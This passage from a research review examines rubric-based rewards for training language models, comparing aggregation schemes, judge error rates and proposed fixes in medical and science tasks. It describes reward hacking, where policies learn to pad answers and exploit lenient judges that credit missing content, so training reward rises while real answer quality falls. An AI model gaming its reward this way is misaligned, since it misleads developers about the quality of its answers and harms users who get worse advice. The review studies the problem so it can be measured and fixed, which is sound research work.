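The four-level version scored 1.5 points lower than ProRubric in two of the three paired training runs and 1.3 points higher in the other. The average difference was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±4 points because there were so few runs. The experiment therefore rules out a benefit as large as the 10-point gain over the weighted sum, but not a benefit or loss of two or three points.

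Scores from other judges don't settle the question. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the two versions almost equally on appropriateness, 20.1 with four levels and 20.3 with two. Doubao-lite scored the four-level version higher in every run, by 2.8 points on average, but that version's responses were also 17% longer, and Doubao-lite tended to score the longer variant higher in other comparisons too.

The edits to the untrained model's answers show how the incentives differ. The table gives the average change in reward from these edits, in points out of 100.

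| Edit | Weighted sum | Verbatim grouping | Holistic score | ProRubric | ProRubric, four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 | −2.7 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

The penalty for a needless test was less than half as large with four levels as with yes/no scoring. This fits how the scales work, because a yes/no judge that finds a serious fault must withhold the whole group's weight, while a four-level judge can take off one level.

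Less severe penalties can be an advantage. For the car-accident prompt, ProRubric has a group for recognising the emergency, worth 59 of the 233 points. A response fails the group if it omits either the advice to seek urgent care or the advice not to eat or drink beforehand. A yes/no judge that follows the description must therefore give no credit for the group to a response that sends the patient straight to hospital but doesn't mention food. Yes/no groups recreate the near-miss problem with more points at stake, and intermediate grades could reduce it.

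The needless test lowered the holistic score even though the checklist didn't forbid it. Unlike a judge that only marks listed criteria, a judge that gives one overall score can consider faults the rubric omits. This flexibility may explain part of the holistic score's success in both studies, regardless of how many levels the score has.

### Wrong verdicts

A response can make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria, even if the judge's verdicts are all correct. A policy can also gain undeserved reward if the judge credits something the response doesn't contain. In the car-accident example, a judge might count a vague remark about seeing a doctor as a list of warning signs. Better aggregation would limit the reward gained from that error, but it would not correct the verdict.

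*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing several judges' yes/no verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows wrong verdicts as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medical: wrong yes | Medical: wrong no | Science: wrong yes | Science: wrong no |
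|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria the judge had newly begun to credit that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

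These shares overstate how much the policy learned to exploit the judge. A criterion can count as newly credited because an unreliable judge marked it unmet at one check and met at the next. As real improvement slows, such reversals make up more of the new credit. But with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward also kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, which reversals alone wouldn't cause.

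The choice of judge also affected HealthBench scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it finished at 31.6%. The final gap of 3.9 points is between the two margins by which holistic scores beat yes/no sums in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but it comes from one training run per judge. The reference panel may exaggerate the difference between the judges, since GPT-OSS-120B's macro F1 against human experts was only 4 to 6 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's.

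Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 criteria that the judge had wrongly credited, by type of error. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge treated something the response only implied as if it were stated, or overlooked missing support. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

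In more than a third of the errors, the judge therefore gave full credit for partial success, although it was instructed to answer no unless the response met every part. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a judge that noticed the missing part could give half credit, which would halve the error, but one that overlooked it would presumably still give full credit. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test graded verdicts, so their result only suggests where intermediate grades might help.

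Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 training responses and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

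Compared with removing general statements, removing the content that should have earned the credit lowered retention by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The drops may be small partly because some of the original responses never met the criterion, or because GPT-5.5 did not remove all the relevant content.

A single wrong verdict can change the direction of training. Suppose four responses earn 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, but the judge gave the first one 0.2 for content it doesn't contain. Its advantage is +1.41, so training makes it more likely. Without the error, its reward would be 0.5 and its advantage −1, so training would make it less likely.

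Fan and Yoon's remedy is a graded reward designed to prevent undeserved credit. The judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the mark for that criterion. If a judge rates satisfaction at 0.9 and support at 0.8, but rates the required content at 0 because it is missing, the response gets no credit for that criterion.

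The full method also revises the criteria during training, adjusts their weights and adds a reward based on whether another model can answer questions from the response. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 13.02 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points. But Dr. GRPO scored 13.28 without any of these changes. With two other models, the full method beat Dr. GRPO by less than a point. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so the results give little evidence that graded marks produced the gains.

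### Missing criteria

More accurate verdicts don't help if the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

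Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded the policy too little for avoiding faults. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that require a response to include something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that forbid something or require claims to be true. Training raised the share of the first kind that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

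*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar reversal to the sum instead, but it also tests the effect of a missing criterion. It adds to every rubric the criterion that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness with and without this criterion.

| | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
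| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points when the reward was a plain sum and by 6.3 to 7.4 points when it was not. Changing the aggregation also helped, by about as much with the criterion as without it. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and fixing one problem doesn't remove the other. The two changes together recovered about 60% of the loss.

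The added criterion had advantages an ordinary one would lack, because it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight and its wording is close to what the physician criteria check. It seems to work mainly by discouraging padding. The training judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric to the answers raised that share to 82%, while deleting each answer's key sentence raised it only to 57%. Developers would still need separate criteria for wrong or missing advice.

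### An experiment on the number of levels

None of these four studies isolates the effect of allowing intermediate grades when criteria are marked separately and combined in a weighted sum. The four-level version of ProRubric comes closest, but it uses rewritten groups of criteria, and a language model scored the results. A direct test would keep the same criteria, weights, judge, sum and starting policy, and vary only the number of levels the judge can use for each criterion (two, three or more). Experts would then score the trained policies' responses without knowing which reward was used to train each policy.

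The experts should also mark individual criteria on responses from late in training. If the policy trained on graded marks did worse, the experts' marks would show whether the judge had given half credit too freely or whether accurate half credit had encouraged padding. The experiment should include prompts where the policy rarely meets a criterion in full, because yes/no marks produce the most ties there and intermediate grades have the best chance of helping.

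Three training runs per format would be too few. Estimating the difference between formats to within one point would take about a dozen runs of each if that difference varies as much from run to run as it did between the two versions of ProRubric.
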